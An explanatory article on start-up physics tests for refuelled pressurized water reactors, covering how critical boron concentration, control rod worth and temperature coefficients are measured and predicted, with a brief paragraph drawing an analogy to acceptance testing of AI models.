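# Measured and predicted values in reactor start-up physics tests, and what a similar acceptance check for AI would need

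## What do start-up physics tests check, and why at almost no power?

Operators carry out start-up physics tests on a nuclear reactor after loading it with fuel and before running it at useful power. They keep the reactor at almost no power, measure a few properties of its core (the part that holds the fuel) and compare each result with a value that engineers calculated beforehand. The operators can move to higher power once each result agrees with its calculated value within a set tolerance, or the engineers have explained or resolved the disagreement.

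The tests described here are for pressurized water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. High-pressure water flows through the core, where it carries away heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Operators measure how much boron the water must contain, how strongly the control rods act and how the core responds to temperature changes. All three measurements concern one quantity, reactivity.

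### The chain reaction and reactivity

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases heat and new neutrons, 2.43 on average. Some of these leak out of the core, and others are absorbed by material that does not split. The reaction can sustain itself despite these losses as long as each fission leads on average to at least one more, according to the US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*.

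Engineers express this with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of fission neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before it. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 (the core is subcritical), sustains itself at a constant rate if k is exactly 1 (critical), and grows if k is above 1 (supercritical). Every reactor in steady operation is critical. The definition doesn't fix how many neutrons there are, so a core can be critical while it produces a few watts or a few thousand megawatts, which makes physics tests at almost no power possible.

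In a working reactor k stays very close to 1, and its distance from 1 is the handier number. Reactivity, written ρ, is

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity is zero in a critical core, negative in a subcritical one and positive in a supercritical one. Its usual unit is the pcm, which is one hundred-thousandth (0.001%). A k of 1.001 corresponds to just under 100 pcm, and a k of 0.99 to about −1,010 pcm.

How large 100 pcm is depends on the small share of neutrons that appear late. The figures come from the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text for plants built by Westinghouse. In uranium-235 fuel, about 99.3% of neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at once, and they live for about a ten-thousandth of a second. The other 0.7% are delayed, appearing some 13 seconds after the fission that led to them, and they stretch the average time between generations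 to about a tenth of a second. With k at 1.001, power then grows by roughly 1% a second, which operators and machinery can easily follow. If every neutron were prompt, the same k would multiply the power some 22,000 times in a second. At a k of 1.007, or about 700 pcm, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and operators can no longer control the reactor by ordinary means. A few hundred pcm is therefore a large amount of positive reactivity, and engineers want to know a core's reactivity much more precisely than that.

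### What boron, control rods and temperature do

Designers put more fuel into a core than it needs at first, because it has to run for 18 to 24 months before refuelling. Boric acid dissolved in the cooling water absorbs much of the resulting surplus of neutrons, since one form of boron, boron-10, captures neutrons readily. The dissolved boron spreads evenly and lowers reactivity throughout the core, so the plant can run with its control rods almost entirely withdrawn and the heat well distributed. As the fuel burns up, operators dilute the boron. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a newer Westinghouse reactor, the cycle ends when about 10 parts per million (ppm) of boron remain.

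The critical boron concentration is the concentration at which the chain reaction just sustains itself. It measures the surplus reactivity of the core as a whole, because more reactive fuel needs more boron to balance it. If the measured concentration differs from the calculated one, the core has more or less surplus reactivity than the designers expected, or another term in the reactivity balance is wrong.

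Control rods also absorb neutrons, but they act locally and quickly. The worth of a rod, or of a bank of rods moved together, is the reactivity it removes when fully inserted. Moving a rod one centimetre changes reactivity far more near the core's mid-height than near its top or bottom, and worth also depends on the rod's horizontal position. Rods matter most when the reactor must stop. A sudden fall in power cools the fuel, which adds reactivity faster than added boron can counter it. The rods must offset this and still keep the core subcritical. Safety analysts also assume that the most effective rod sticks outside the core. The shutdown margin is the reactivity by which the remaining rods would hold the core below critical, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the rod worths.

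Temperature affects reactivity through both the fuel and the water. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, which captures neutrons within certain energy ranges without splitting. As the fuel heats up, those ranges widen and the uranium-238 captures more neutrons. Hotter fuel therefore always lowers reactivity, and because this happens almost instantly, it is the first effect to slow any unwanted rise in power.

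The effect of the water is less dependable. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so more of them leak out or are captured, which lowers reactivity. But less dense water also carries less boron within the core, which raises reactivity. In an NRC example, warming the water by 1°F from 500°F (260°C) changes reactivity by −17 pcm with no boron and by −8 pcm with 500 ppm of boron. Above about 1,400 ppm, warming the water raises reactivity. Regulators once required the water's effect to be negative in all Westinghouse cores. Longer cycles need more fuel and therefore more boron, and plants are now allowed to run with a positive effect under certain conditions. They rely on the fuel's stronger effect to keep the total negative as power rises.

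The isothermal temperature coefficient combines both effects. It is the change in reactivity per degree when fuel and water change temperature by the same amount. Boron concentration is usually near its highest at the beginning of a cycle, so the water's contribution is likely to be least favourable at start-up.

### Every refuelling makes a new core

At a refuelling, operators take out the most heavily used fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), put in fresh ones and move many of the others. The fuel that stays has lost uranium-235 and gained plutonium, which also splits, and it has collected fission products that absorb neutrons. One of them, samarium-149, is stable and lowers reactivity by about 650 pcm once it has built up. Fresh assemblies may contain solid absorbers that burn away during the cycle. The new arrangement has its own critical boron concentration, rod worths and temperature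 coefficient, so operators cannot take these values from last cycle's measurements.

Engineers run a new calculation for the new core with a design code, the computer program approved for the purpose, and check that the results stay within the plant's safety limits. A voluntary industry standard, ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, covers what comes next. Its 2011 edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors*, sets out the minimum testing needed to confirm that "the reconstructed core is the same as the designed core". It requires operators to carry out the tests by an acceptable method, determine whether the results agree with the predictions within criteria set beforehand, and document both steps.

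The aim extends beyond the quantities measured. A plant's safety analysis covers accidents that nobody would stage in a real reactor, such as the violent ejection of a control rod, and it depends on many calculated properties that nobody will measure. The standard assumes that the same accepted methods produce both the core design and the test predictions. So if the code correctly predicts the boron concentration, the rod worths and the temperature coefficient of the core actually in the vessel, there are grounds to trust its results for the same core in conditions beyond the tests. This inference is strong for ruling out a gross error, such as a batch of fuel with the wrong enrichment (its share of uranium-235), but weaker for any error that does not affect the measured quantities.

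A second assumption in the standard is that the core will operate within the range of experience of the plant or its sister plants. The American Nuclear Society therefore advises reviewing the test programme, and perhaps adding tests, when designers significantly change the type of fuel assembly, the enrichment or the solid absorbers, or when a cycle ends unexpectedly early. A short list of measurements is enough for a reload largely because so many similar cores have already operated.

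Start-up tests measure these quantities in other types of reactor as well as in pressurized water reactors. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) surveyed past start-ups of gas-cooled, molten-salt and sodium-cooled reactors and of a small reactor built for space. The teams worked in different countries and decades, but all had measured the approach to criticality, the reactivity of the control rods or drums, and the temperature and power coefficients.

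### Why the tests take place at hot zero power

Operators make the main measurements at hot zero power, when the core is at operating temperature and critical but producing almost no heat. The plant warms up over many hours, mostly with heat from the large pumps that circulate the water and residual heat from used fuel, rather than from the chain reaction. The plant-operations chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* therefore places plant heat-up before reactor start-up. In one large American plant, the temperature at hot zero power is 560°F (about 293°C).

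One reason to test at almost no power is that a disagreement between measurement and calculation then has fewer possible causes. The fuel and water are at nearly the same temperature throughout the core. At full power the fuel is far hotter than the water, by amounts that vary from place to place, and in the NRC's example for the end of a first cycle, heating the fuel alone reduces reactivity by about 1,000 pcm. A freshly refuelled core also contains almost no xenon-135, a fission product that captures neutrons extremely well, because xenon-135 takes about two days at power to reach a steady level and has almost gone three days after a shutdown.

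The other reason is safety, since a wrong prediction is less dangerous when the core produces almost no heat. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68, 2013), the governing document for new plants, calls for licensees to order the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. It also notes that faults are easier to fix while few radioactive fission products have built up. The protection is not complete, because operators rely on the rods to stop the reaction before they have measured the rods' worth. They accept this because the calculated worths include margins, the water still contains boron, and they have checked that the rods drop properly.

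Tests at hot zero power cannot check properties that appear only when the core generates significant heat, such as the distribution of power under those conditions. These properties must be measured later.

### From fuel loading to full power

Under NRC guidance for new plants, the licensee tests pumps, valves, instruments and protection systems before any fuel arrives. These tests have typically taken at least nine months, and the start-up tests that follow have taken at least another three.

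Comparison with prediction begins with the first step, fuel loading. Operators monitor the neutron level continuously as assemblies go in, with reactivities calculated in advance and rules for what to do if the readings deviate. They independently verify that fuel and control components are in the right places. Once the core is full, they check the instruments, the shutdown margin and the time each rod takes to drop. They repeat the drop for any rod whose time is more than two standard deviations from the rest.

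Operators then bring the reactor to criticality for the first time. In plants that do this by dilution, they withdraw the rods first and then slowly reduce the boron. They have a prediction of the boron concentration and rod positions at which the core should become critical, and a plan in case it does not. The approach must be slow enough that power would take more than a minute to grow tenfold.

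The low-power tests follow, normally below 5% of full power, and far below that for the hot-zero-power measurements. Operators determine the temperature coefficient and the worth of the control rods, and use the rod worths to confirm that the shutdown margin will hold with the most effective rod stuck out. The licensee must evaluate and approve these results before raising power. The plant then pauses again at about 25, 50 and 75% power so that designated staff can review the results before it continues. Under the guide, predictions for tests during this ascent should use real or expected values of the plant's properties. The deliberately pessimistic values from the accident analysis would be of little use, because a plant that is working properly ought to differ from them.

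A reload goes through fuel loading, criticality, physics tests and higher power in the same order, but the programme is much shorter. ANSI/ANS-19.6.1 covers only the physics tests. It does not cover first cores, rod-drop timing, visual checks of the loaded fuel or instrument calibration, although the last three are also part of ensuring that the core behaves as designed. The current edition is ANSI's *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2019), reaffirmed in 2024. The changes described in the American Nuclear Society's *ANS publishes revised standard on PWR reload startup physics tests* (2020) are modest. The main one moves the distinction between review criteria and acceptance criteria from the appendix into the body of the standard. Failing a review criterion triggers an investigation, while the plant must meet or resolve acceptance criteria before raising power.

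Regulatory Guide 1.68 describes methods that NRC staff will accept, but a licensee may propose others. Revision 4, from June 2013, was still the newest version in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, as updated in February 2026. In 2023 the NRC decided to revise the guide to merge related guides and update references to international standards. It had found no problem with the guide's technical content.

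An AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, also exists before anyone has measured what it does. Developers train it by having a computer adjust billions of internal numbers, step by step, to reduce the model's errors on a huge stock of text and tasks. The model's capabilities are what it can do when someone sets it up to perform as well as possible. Its behaviour is what it tends to do in given circumstances, expressed where possible as a rate. Evaluations are tests that measure either. To accept a model the way operators accept a core, developers would have to predict its evaluation results closely enough that a mismatch would be a reason to stop.

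## How are boron concentration, rod worth and temperature coefficient measured?

Rod worth and the temperature coefficient both describe changes in reactivity, and operators read both from one instrument, the reactivity computer. The critical boron concentration comes from chemical analysis of the cooling water, usually with a small correction in pcm. Dominion Energy's *Surry Unit 1 Cycle 30 Startup Physics Tests Report* (2020) provides an example of all three measurements, from a reload at a plant in Virginia. The core became critical at 01:20 on 29 November 2019, and the log lists the last rod worth result at 09:20 that morning.

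### From a detector signal to reactivity

The reactivity computer takes its signal from neutron detectors outside the core. The signal shows how many neutrons there are, but a core can have the same number of neutrons at many different reactivities. The computer must therefore calculate reactivity from how the number changes over time, allowing for delayed neutrons.

Delayed neutrons come from precursors, fission products that release a neutron when they decay. Physicists sort precursors into six groups by how fast they decay. *Study of flux redistribution and shadowing effect in rod worth measurements* (Stefani, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) lists the constants for each group in a small Brazilian research reactor. The half-lives range from about 54 seconds for the slowest group to about a fifth of a second for the fastest.

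The point kinetics equations describe how neutrons and precursors change together. They treat the core as a single point, so the number of neutrons rises and falls everywhere in the same proportion:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β)/Λ] n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ/Λ) n − λᵢCᵢ

Here n is the number of neutrons, ρ the reactivity and Λ the average time between one generation of prompt neutrons and the next. Cᵢ is the number of precursors in group i, λᵢ their decay rate, and βᵢ the fraction of all fission neutrons that they supply. β is the sum of the six fractions. The last term of the first equation is the supply of delayed neutrons, and the second equation gives the change in the number of precursors as fission produces them and they decay.

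A designer would put in ρ and solve for n. The reactivity computer has n from the detector and solves for ρ:

ρ = β + (Λ/n)(dn/dt) − (Λ/n) Σ λᵢCᵢ

It calculates each Cᵢ by solving the second equation forward in time, using the recorded signal. This requires the initial number of precursors, which can be calculated from the neutron level only if that level has been steady for some time. *Investigations of reactivity worth measurement in a fast neutron reactor* (2017) therefore recommends starting from a stable critical state, and adds that the scatter in the result depends closely on the noise in the detector current.

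The calculation does not require the actual number of neutrons. If the detector registers one neutron in a billion, n and every Cᵢ shrink by the same factor, which cancels. The factor cancels only while it stays constant, and a false signal added to the true one does not cancel. Most of the known problems with these measurements come from a changing factor or a false signal.

Operators check the computer before they use it. They pull a rod bank out a few steps, which adds a small constant reactivity, and let the neutron level rise. After a short settling time the level grows exponentially, and the time it takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) is the period, T. Period and reactivity are tied together by the inhour equation, which follows from the same two equations:

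ρ = Λ/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

With the Brazilian constants, a reactivity of 40 pcm gives a period of about 156 seconds. Blake's *Investigation of Error Sources During Core Reactivity Measurements* describes a typical check. The operators added 40 pcm, watched the signal rise from 19% to 85% of full scale, and then pushed the rods back in until the reactivity was −13 pcm. They timed the rise on the chart and compared it with the design value for 40 pcm. The start-ups Blake studied required agreement within 4%, and another plant required 2%.

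The check catches faults in the electronics and the arithmetic, but it can miss errors in the delayed-neutron constants. The design periods also depend on these constants, so if the table of periods and the computer use the same wrong values, their results will still agree.

### Boron: a water sample and a small correction

To measure boron concentration, operators hold the critical core steady, sample the cooling water and measure the boron in the samples. The predicted value applies to a core with every rod fully withdrawn, but the bank that controls the reactor is often still slightly inserted. It absorbs some neutrons, so the core is critical with less boron than it would need with the rods out, and the engineers add the difference to the measured value.

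Suppose the samples contain 1,500 ppm of boron and the part of the bank still in the core is worth 80 pcm. If each ppm is worth 8 pcm, removing the rods would require another 80 / 8 = 10 ppm, so the corrected result is 1,510 ppm. A similar correction accounts for water that is not quite at the planned temperature.

Operators can measure the 80 pcm by moving the bank to its end position and reading the change on the reactivity computer. At one plant they did this about three times and took the average. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-19.6.1-2005* allows them to use the predicted worth instead, as long as the inserted part is worth no more than 200 pcm or 20% of the whole bank, whichever is smaller. That limit keeps the effect of a prediction error small. In the example, a 10% error in the predicted rod worth would shift the boron result by 1 ppm.

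At Surry, the corrected measurement of boron concentration was 1,588 ppm and the prediction was 1,589 ppm. The operators repeated the measurement with one control bank, bank B, fully inserted, and found 1,410 ppm against a predicted 1,407 ppm. The engineers had shifted this second prediction by the 1 ppm difference from the first test, so that the comparison tested only the effect of the bank.

The two boron concentrations also give the boron worth. The reactivity computer measured bank B's worth as 1,338 pcm, and the bank replaced 1,588 − 1,410 = 178 ppm of boron, so the boron was worth 7.52 pcm per ppm. The predicted value was 7.66.

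### Rod worth by dilution

The oldest of the usual methods measures rod worth by inserting the rods while diluting the boron. Operators feed pure water into the cooling system, so the boron concentration falls and reactivity slowly rises. When it has risen a little, they push the rod bank in a few steps, and reactivity drops at once. They repeat this until the bank is fully inserted. The recorded reactivity forms a sawtooth pattern. The height of each drop is the worth of those few steps, and the sum of the drops is the worth of the bank.

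The core stays close to critical throughout, and each movement is small enough for the reactivity computer to follow accurately, so dilution relies less on theory than the faster methods do. But it is slow. Ross and Beck (1980), in *Control Rod Reactivity Worth Determination by the Rod Swap Technique*, give the usual rate at their Virginia utility as 300 to 500 pcm an hour. The four control banks of a typical reload were worth about 5,500 pcm in total, and measuring them during both insertion and withdrawal took 22 to 37 hours. The operators did not measure the shutdown banks, which stay withdrawn in normal operation. Dilution also leaves the plant with a large volume of borated water to process.

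### Rod swap

Rod swap needs only one slow measurement. Operators use boron dilution to measure the worth of the bank with the highest predicted worth, called the reference bank. Once it is fully inserted, they hold the boron concentration and temperature constant. Then they insert another bank, the test bank, while withdrawing the reference bank just enough to keep the core critical. When the test bank is fully in, they record the reference bank's position. The greater the test bank's worth, the further the reference bank has to be withdrawn.

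Ross and Beck write the balance as

R = ΔR + T

where R is the worth of the whole reference bank, ΔR the worth of the part still inserted after the swap, and T the worth of the test bank. In an earlier cycle at Surry the reference bank was worth 1,405 pcm. After the swap with bank D it stood at 185 steps out of 228, and the part still in the core was worth 148 pcm. Bank D was therefore worth 1,405 − 148 = 1,257 pcm, against a prediction of 1,205.

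The core is rarely exactly critical when the engineers take the reading, and the water may have warmed slightly. They convert these differences into pcm, divide by the worth of one step of the reference bank, and correct that bank's position by the result. For bank A in the same test, a correction of 14 pcm at 9 pcm per step changed the position from 96 steps to 94.

A larger complication is that rod banks affect each other. Inserting one bank shifts neutrons towards other parts of the core, where a second bank may absorb more or fewer of them. Operators measure the reference bank with no other rods in the core, but during the swap the test bank is also inserted. Camden, Palowitch and Tuley (1982) note in *Rod Bank Worth Measurements Utilizing Bank Exchange* that the reference bank's worth generally cannot be measured directly with the test bank present. The Westinghouse method therefore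 corrects the measured value with a multiplying factor from the design code. Ross and Beck instead keep the measured value and recalculate the prediction for the two banks together.

Partly inserting the reference bank can substantially change the calculated worth of another bank. At North Anna, the utility's other plant, it lowered one bank's calculated worth from 713 to 600 pcm and raised another's from 789 to 905 pcm, changes of about 15%.

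The swaps themselves are quick. In the 2019 start-up at Surry the operators diluted the reference bank in at a target rate of 1,100 pcm an hour and then swapped five banks, from the weakest to the strongest. The log has the reference bank at 05:03 and the total at 09:20. Dominion Energy gives these results:

| Bank | Predicted (pcm) | Measured (pcm) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 299 | 287 | 4.0% |
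| C | 662 | 622 | 6.1% |
| SA | 980 | 951 | 3.0% |
| D | 1,061 | 1,033 | 2.7% |
| SB | 1,100 | 1,067 | 3.0% |
| B (reference) | 1,386 | 1,338 | 3.5% |
| All six | 5,490 | 5,298 | 3.5% |

All six banks came out weaker than predicted, most by about the same percentage. These results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because R and ΔR both come from the measurement of the reference bank. If that measurement is 3% too low, every swapped bank will also be about 3% too low.

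### Dynamic rod worth measurement

The fastest method lets the core go subcritical. Operators start from a steady neutron level, drive one bank in at full speed without stopping, and record the falling signal. They then withdraw the bank and wait for the level to recover. Westinghouse's *DRWM*, a product description from 2017, gives about 7 minutes for moving each bank and 6 minutes for recovery. Measuring all nine banks of a large plant takes about two hours, and operators do not have to change the boron concentration.

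The company puts the average time saved over rod swap at about ten hours. The saving cannot be that large at every plant, because Surry measured all its rod worths by swap in little more than four hours. The saving over dilution is clearer. *On the Calculation of Adjoint Neutron Flux in a Typical PWR* (Goričanec, Snoj and Kromar, 2022) gives about 15 minutes per bank for rod insertion, a similar method, and about four hours for dilution at the Krško plant in Slovenia.

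This method depends more heavily on calculation. A whole bank may remove more than 1,000 pcm within minutes, and the neutrons shift to other parts of the core as it goes in. *First Application of Large Reactivity Measurement through Rod Drop* (2021) explains that point kinetics requires the neutron distribution to keep its shape during the measurement, so this shift violates the model's assumption. The detectors add to the problem because they sit outside the core and respond mainly to the nearest fuel.

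Stefani and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They dropped a control bank into the Brazilian reactor and recorded the drop with four detectors placed around the core. Point kinetics converted the four signals into −3,007, −3,214, −3,592 and −4,850 pcm. A power reactor would not normally show such a large spread, because the Brazilian reactor is tiny and the bank was very strong for a core that size. But the cause is the same in both, and averaging the readings would not correct for it.

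At Krško the engineers apply two calculated corrections. One converts the worth measured while the bank moves quickly into the worth it would have in a settled core. The other allows for the changed distribution of neutrons at the detectors. The reference calculation by Goričanec and colleagues put this second factor between 0.84 and 1.14, depending on the bank, so the detector signal can be anywhere from about 16% lower to about 14% higher than the neutron level in the core would imply. When they wrote, Krško was using factors from a single two-dimensional calculation for the plant's first cycle. Their best alternative method stayed within about 2% of the reference, which was itself a simulation.

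The Westinghouse version, described in *Dynamic Rod Worth Measurement* (Chao, Chapman and colleagues, 2000), uses three-dimensional simulations of the moving rods. *Methodology of the Westinghouse dynamic rod worth measurement technique* reports that its accuracy was comparable with that of dilution and rod swap in early tests at two units of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. This evidence comes from the developer and the plant's owner, but the comparison with dilution is the right kind of test because dilution depends far less on the simulations being tested. The American Nuclear Society added the method to its list of acceptable methods in the 2005 edition of its standard.

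### Warming and cooling the water

To measure the isothermal temperature coefficient, operators warm the water by a few degrees, cool it again, and divide the change in reactivity by the change in temperature. They change the temperature slowly so that the fuel stays at the same temperature as the water. At Surry, operators controlled the temperature by releasing steam to the condenser. They warmed the water by 3.66°F (about 2°C) and measured −1.583 pcm per °F, then cooled it by 3.34°F and measured −1.958. The average was −1.771, compared with a prediction of −2.267.

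A coefficient of −1.583 pcm/°F over 3.66°F changes reactivity by less than 6 pcm, whereas the rod banks in the same core were worth hundreds. With a change this small, anything else that disturbs reactivity during the test, such as a slow change in boron, can distort the result. Measuring during both warming and cooling helps. A steady upward drift in reactivity makes the coefficient look less negative during warming and more negative during cooling, so averaging the two values cancels it. A drift of about 0.7 pcm during each measurement would be enough to explain the gap between the two Surry values.

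Safety limits often apply to the effect of the water alone, the moderator temperature coefficient. Operators cannot measure it separately at hot zero power, since the fuel warms with the water. They take the measured total and subtract a predicted coefficient for the fuel:

−1.771 − (−1.65) = −0.121 pcm per °F

The predicted part is 93% of the measured total. If the fuel prediction were wrong by 10%, the error would be larger than the moderator coefficient. Such an error would not have mattered at Surry, where the limit was +6.0. Dominion Energy also lists a measurement uncertainty of +0.5, which the −0.121 does not include, but adding it would still leave the result far below the limit. The accuracy of the fuel prediction would matter much more at a plant closer to its limit.

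### When the signal is wrong

Reactivity traces sometimes have the wrong shape. Reactivity should stay constant after a rod movement, but in several start-ups that Blake examined it kept drifting up or down. Plots of reactivity against temperature should have been straight but were curved, as were the parts of the saw-tooth trace that should have been straight during dilution.

Blake looked for the cause with a simulator made of two point kinetics models, one for the core and one for the reactivity computer, with a detector model between them. Some possible causes could be ruled out without simulation. A drift in boron or temperature would not switch on and off with the rods. If the core had been producing enough heat to warm the fuel, raising the neutron level tenfold would have made the effect obvious, and it did not. If the fuel temperature had lagged behind the water temperature, the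 curve would have bent the other way. Simulated changes in the neutron distribution did not reproduce the shape of the trace, and neither did wrong delayed-neutron constants that still let the computer pass its 4% check.

Gamma radiation was the explanation that worked. Used fuel gives off gamma rays, which produce a small constant current in the detectors, independent of the chain reaction. With a background of 2% of full scale, the simulated trace matched almost exactly, while 1% bent it too little and 3% too much. Blake then used the same 2% for the temperature and dilution tests, and it reproduced the curvature there too. This is fairly strong evidence because, although Blake adjusted the underlying reactivity in each simulation to fit the neutron signal, the gamma level was already fixed and it alone produced the curvature.

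The two per cent refers to full scale, so it makes up a tenth of the reading when the signal stands at 20% of full scale. The computer then registers a smaller proportional change than the true one, so reactivity changes look too small. In the simulations, a true temperature coefficient of −7 pcm per °F came out as about −3, and the worth of a rod movement came out about 13% too low. The reactivity computer had passed its check in these start-ups. The size of the error depends on the neutron level and on how the engineers read the chart, so no fixed correction can remove it. Blake saw no reliable way to find it except to simulate the test. One anomaly, a fall in reactivity after the rods had stopped moving, remained unexplained, though Blake suspected the hardware between the core and the computer.

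### How independent are the measurements?

A comparison between measurement and prediction is most convincing when the two are independent, and in these tests they are not fully independent. The design code that produces the predictions may also supply the worth of the rods left in the core during the boron test, the correction for banks that affect each other, the conversion from fast to settled rod worth, and the fuel's part of the temperature coefficient. Westinghouse supplies both the corrections for its dynamic method and the predictions that the results are meant to test.

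The reactivity computer also uses a shared number, β. *Investigations of reactivity worth measurement in a fast neutron reactor* points out that inverse kinetics gives reactivity as a relative value, in units of β. Converting it to pcm requires multiplying by β, which comes from nuclear data and calculation, not from the test. If β is 3% too low, every measured rod worth and temperature coefficient will be 3% too small.

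Boron concentration provides a partial check, since a water sample does not depend on β or on the detectors. At Surry, bank B replaced 178 ppm of boron, 1.7% less than the predicted 181 ppm. The reactivity computer measured the same bank's worth as 3.5% below prediction. Some of the shortfall therefore appears in both measurements and is probably real. The rest could come from the computer's scale or from the predicted worth of boron. An error of 1 or 2 ppm in the samples would make even this conclusion less certain.

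A test can still be useful when its measured and predicted values share a calculation. The critical position of a bank after a swap is observed on the core itself, and no correction factor can hide a large error in it. However, the shared calculation can hide an error of a few per cent that affects both values in the same way. Regulators have worried about a related problem, where the test predictions and the safety analysis come from different codes. When the NRC accepted rod swap for the Virginia plants in 1980, it required a committee at each site to compare the two sets of predictions for total rod worth and shutdown margin before every start-up.

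Predictions can also influence which measurement is accepted. In a study of rod swap, Westinghouse calculated the effects of deliberately exaggerated errors in the fuel's enrichment and previous use. Errors of that size would have shown up plainly in the boron concentration and the power distribution. The company concluded that a large discrepancy in a single bank is most likely a measurement error. Its engineers met such a case during the first start-up of a large plant, where control bank D measured 1,222.6 pcm by dilution. This result stood out when compared with the predictions and the boron changes for all the banks. They repeated the measurement and got 1,361.6 pcm, 11% more, although the change in boron was almost the same both times, at 130 and 131 ppm. They kept the second value, and had good reason to, given the boron changes. But they repeated the measurement only because the first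 value seemed wrong, and they never found out what had caused the difference.

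## How are the values predicted, and how accurate are the predictions?

A design code starts from a description of a core: its dimensions and materials, the temperature, the rod positions and the boron concentration. From these it calculates the multiplication factor, k, and how the neutrons spread through the core. Engineers get all three start-up predictions by running this calculation several times. For the critical boron concentration, they vary the boron in the model until k equals 1. For the worth of a rod bank, they calculate k with the bank withdrawn and again with it inserted:

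worth = 1/k(in) − 1/k(out)

The predicted 1,386 pcm for bank B at Surry corresponds to a fall in k from 1 to about 0.9863. To predict the isothermal temperature coefficient, the engineers repeat the calculation with the fuel and water a few degrees warmer.

An error in the code affects the three predictions by different amounts. Suppose the code overestimates every k by 0.5%. The error enters both terms of the rod worth, so the prediction for bank B moves only from 1,386 to 1,379 pcm. The boron prediction moves by about 65 ppm, because the engineers have to add that much boron to the model to bring k back to 1. Boron concentration therefore tests whether the code calculates the overall balance of neutrons correctly, while rod worths and the temperature coefficient test how well it calculates the effect of a change.

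### From nuclear data to a whole core

The calculation begins with nuclear data, chiefly cross-sections, which give the probability that a neutron of a certain energy will bounce off a nucleus, be captured by it or split it. These probabilities vary enormously with energy, and a neutron loses nearly all of its energy between release and absorption. Tracking neutrons of every energy through every fuel rod of a large core takes a lot of computing, so most design codes work in stages, each of which simplifies the result of the one before.

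*Analysis of the European results on the HTTR's core physics benchmarks* (Raepsaet, Damian and colleagues, 2003) describes several such chains, which European laboratories applied to a Japanese gas-cooled reactor. The French chain sorts neutrons into 172 energy groups and calculates how they behave in a single fuel rod and then in a whole block of fuel. It then averages the block's properties over volume and energy, reducing the number of groups to eight. One of the Dutch chains ends with two groups. Codes for pressurized water reactors treat each type of fuel assembly in much the same way.

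The averaging has to preserve the number of neutrons that the block absorbs and produces, so each cross-section is weighted by the number of neutrons at that place and energy. That number depends partly on what surrounds the block. Analysts usually assume that the block is surrounded by endless copies of itself, which is reasonable in the middle of a large, regular core but poor at an edge.

In the last stage, the code places the averaged blocks side by side and balances the neutrons in each of them. With a single energy group, the balance is

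−∇·(D∇φ) + Σₐφ = (1/k) νΣ_f φ

Here φ is the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through a place each second. The first term is the net leakage into neighbouring blocks, which depends on the diffusion coefficient D. The second is absorption, and the right-hand side is the production of new neutrons by fission, divided by k. With more groups, each has its own equation, which includes extra terms for neutrons that slow down from one group into another. The code finds the value of k at which the equations balance everywhere.

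Monte Carlo codes avoid most of the averaging. They follow millions of simulated neutrons one by one through a detailed model of the core, using random numbers to determine what happens at each collision. This takes longer, and the result has a statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of simulated neutrons grows.

A reload adds another calculation, to find out what the used fuel now contains. For each kind of nucleus the code solves an equation of the form

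dN/dt = production − (σₐφ + λ)N

where N is the number of nuclei, σₐφ the rate at which each one absorbs neutrons and λ its rate of decay. The code steps through the earlier cycles, using the power that each assembly produced. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, a typical cycle draws some 21,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of uranium. If the code put too much of last cycle's power in one assembly, it will also get this cycle's fuel wrong.

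### Bias and spread

Engineers cannot learn the total error of such a chain by inspecting its stages, since errors in different stages may add up or cancel. They learn it by comparing many predictions with measurements. If dᵢ is the predicted value minus the measured value in comparison i, and there are N comparisons, then

bias: b = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

spread: s = √[Σ(dᵢ − b)² / (N − 1)]

The bias is the code's average error, which engineers can subtract from the next prediction. The spread is the typical size of the error that remains after this correction, and it is the natural starting point for a tolerance. If the errors follow a bell curve and future cores resemble past ones, about 95% of future results should fall within two spreads of the corrected prediction.

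A published set of measurements allows a small worked example. Horelik, Herman and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark for Evaluation And Validation of Reactor Simulations*, known as BEAVRS, describe two cycles of a commercial pressurized water reactor whose owner wished to remain anonymous. One Monte Carlo calculation of the first core at hot zero power compares with the measured boron concentrations as follows:

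| Banks inserted | Calculated (ppm) | Measured (ppm) | Difference (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 984 | 975 | +9 |
| D | 923 | 902 | +21 |
| C, D | 826 | 810 | +16 |
| A, B, C, D | 688 | 686 | +2 |
| A, B, C, D and three shutdown banks | 502 | 508 | −6 |

The bias is +8.4 ppm and the spread is 10.8 ppm. At 8 pcm per ppm, the largest difference is about 170 pcm. The statistical uncertainty of the calculation was never more than 0.4 ppm, but it is almost no use for estimating the real error, because it covers only random variation in the simulated neutrons and not mistakes in the nuclear data or in the description of the core.

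The table's 12 ppm difference for bank D is large relative to the measured value. Inserting the bank lowered the critical boron concentration by 73 ppm in the reactor and by 61 ppm in the calculation, 16% less. For all seven banks together, the calculated reduction was 3% too large. Errors of a few ppm in measuring the water samples could explain much of the difference for bank D, but not necessarily all of it. A proper validation needs results from many cores, because the five results from this one share the same fuel and nuclear data and are a poor basis for estimating a general bias.

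Part of any spread comes from the measurements, and part from cores that differ slightly from their drawings. Physicists have worked out both contributions for six other cores measured at zero power. The total uncertainty in the critical boron concentration ranged from 7 to 22 ppm. In four of the six, imperfect knowledge of the core's materials and dimensions contributed more than the boron measurement. These uncertainties alone may therefore account for a disagreement of 10 ppm, and comparisons of this kind cannot show that a code is accurate to 2 ppm.

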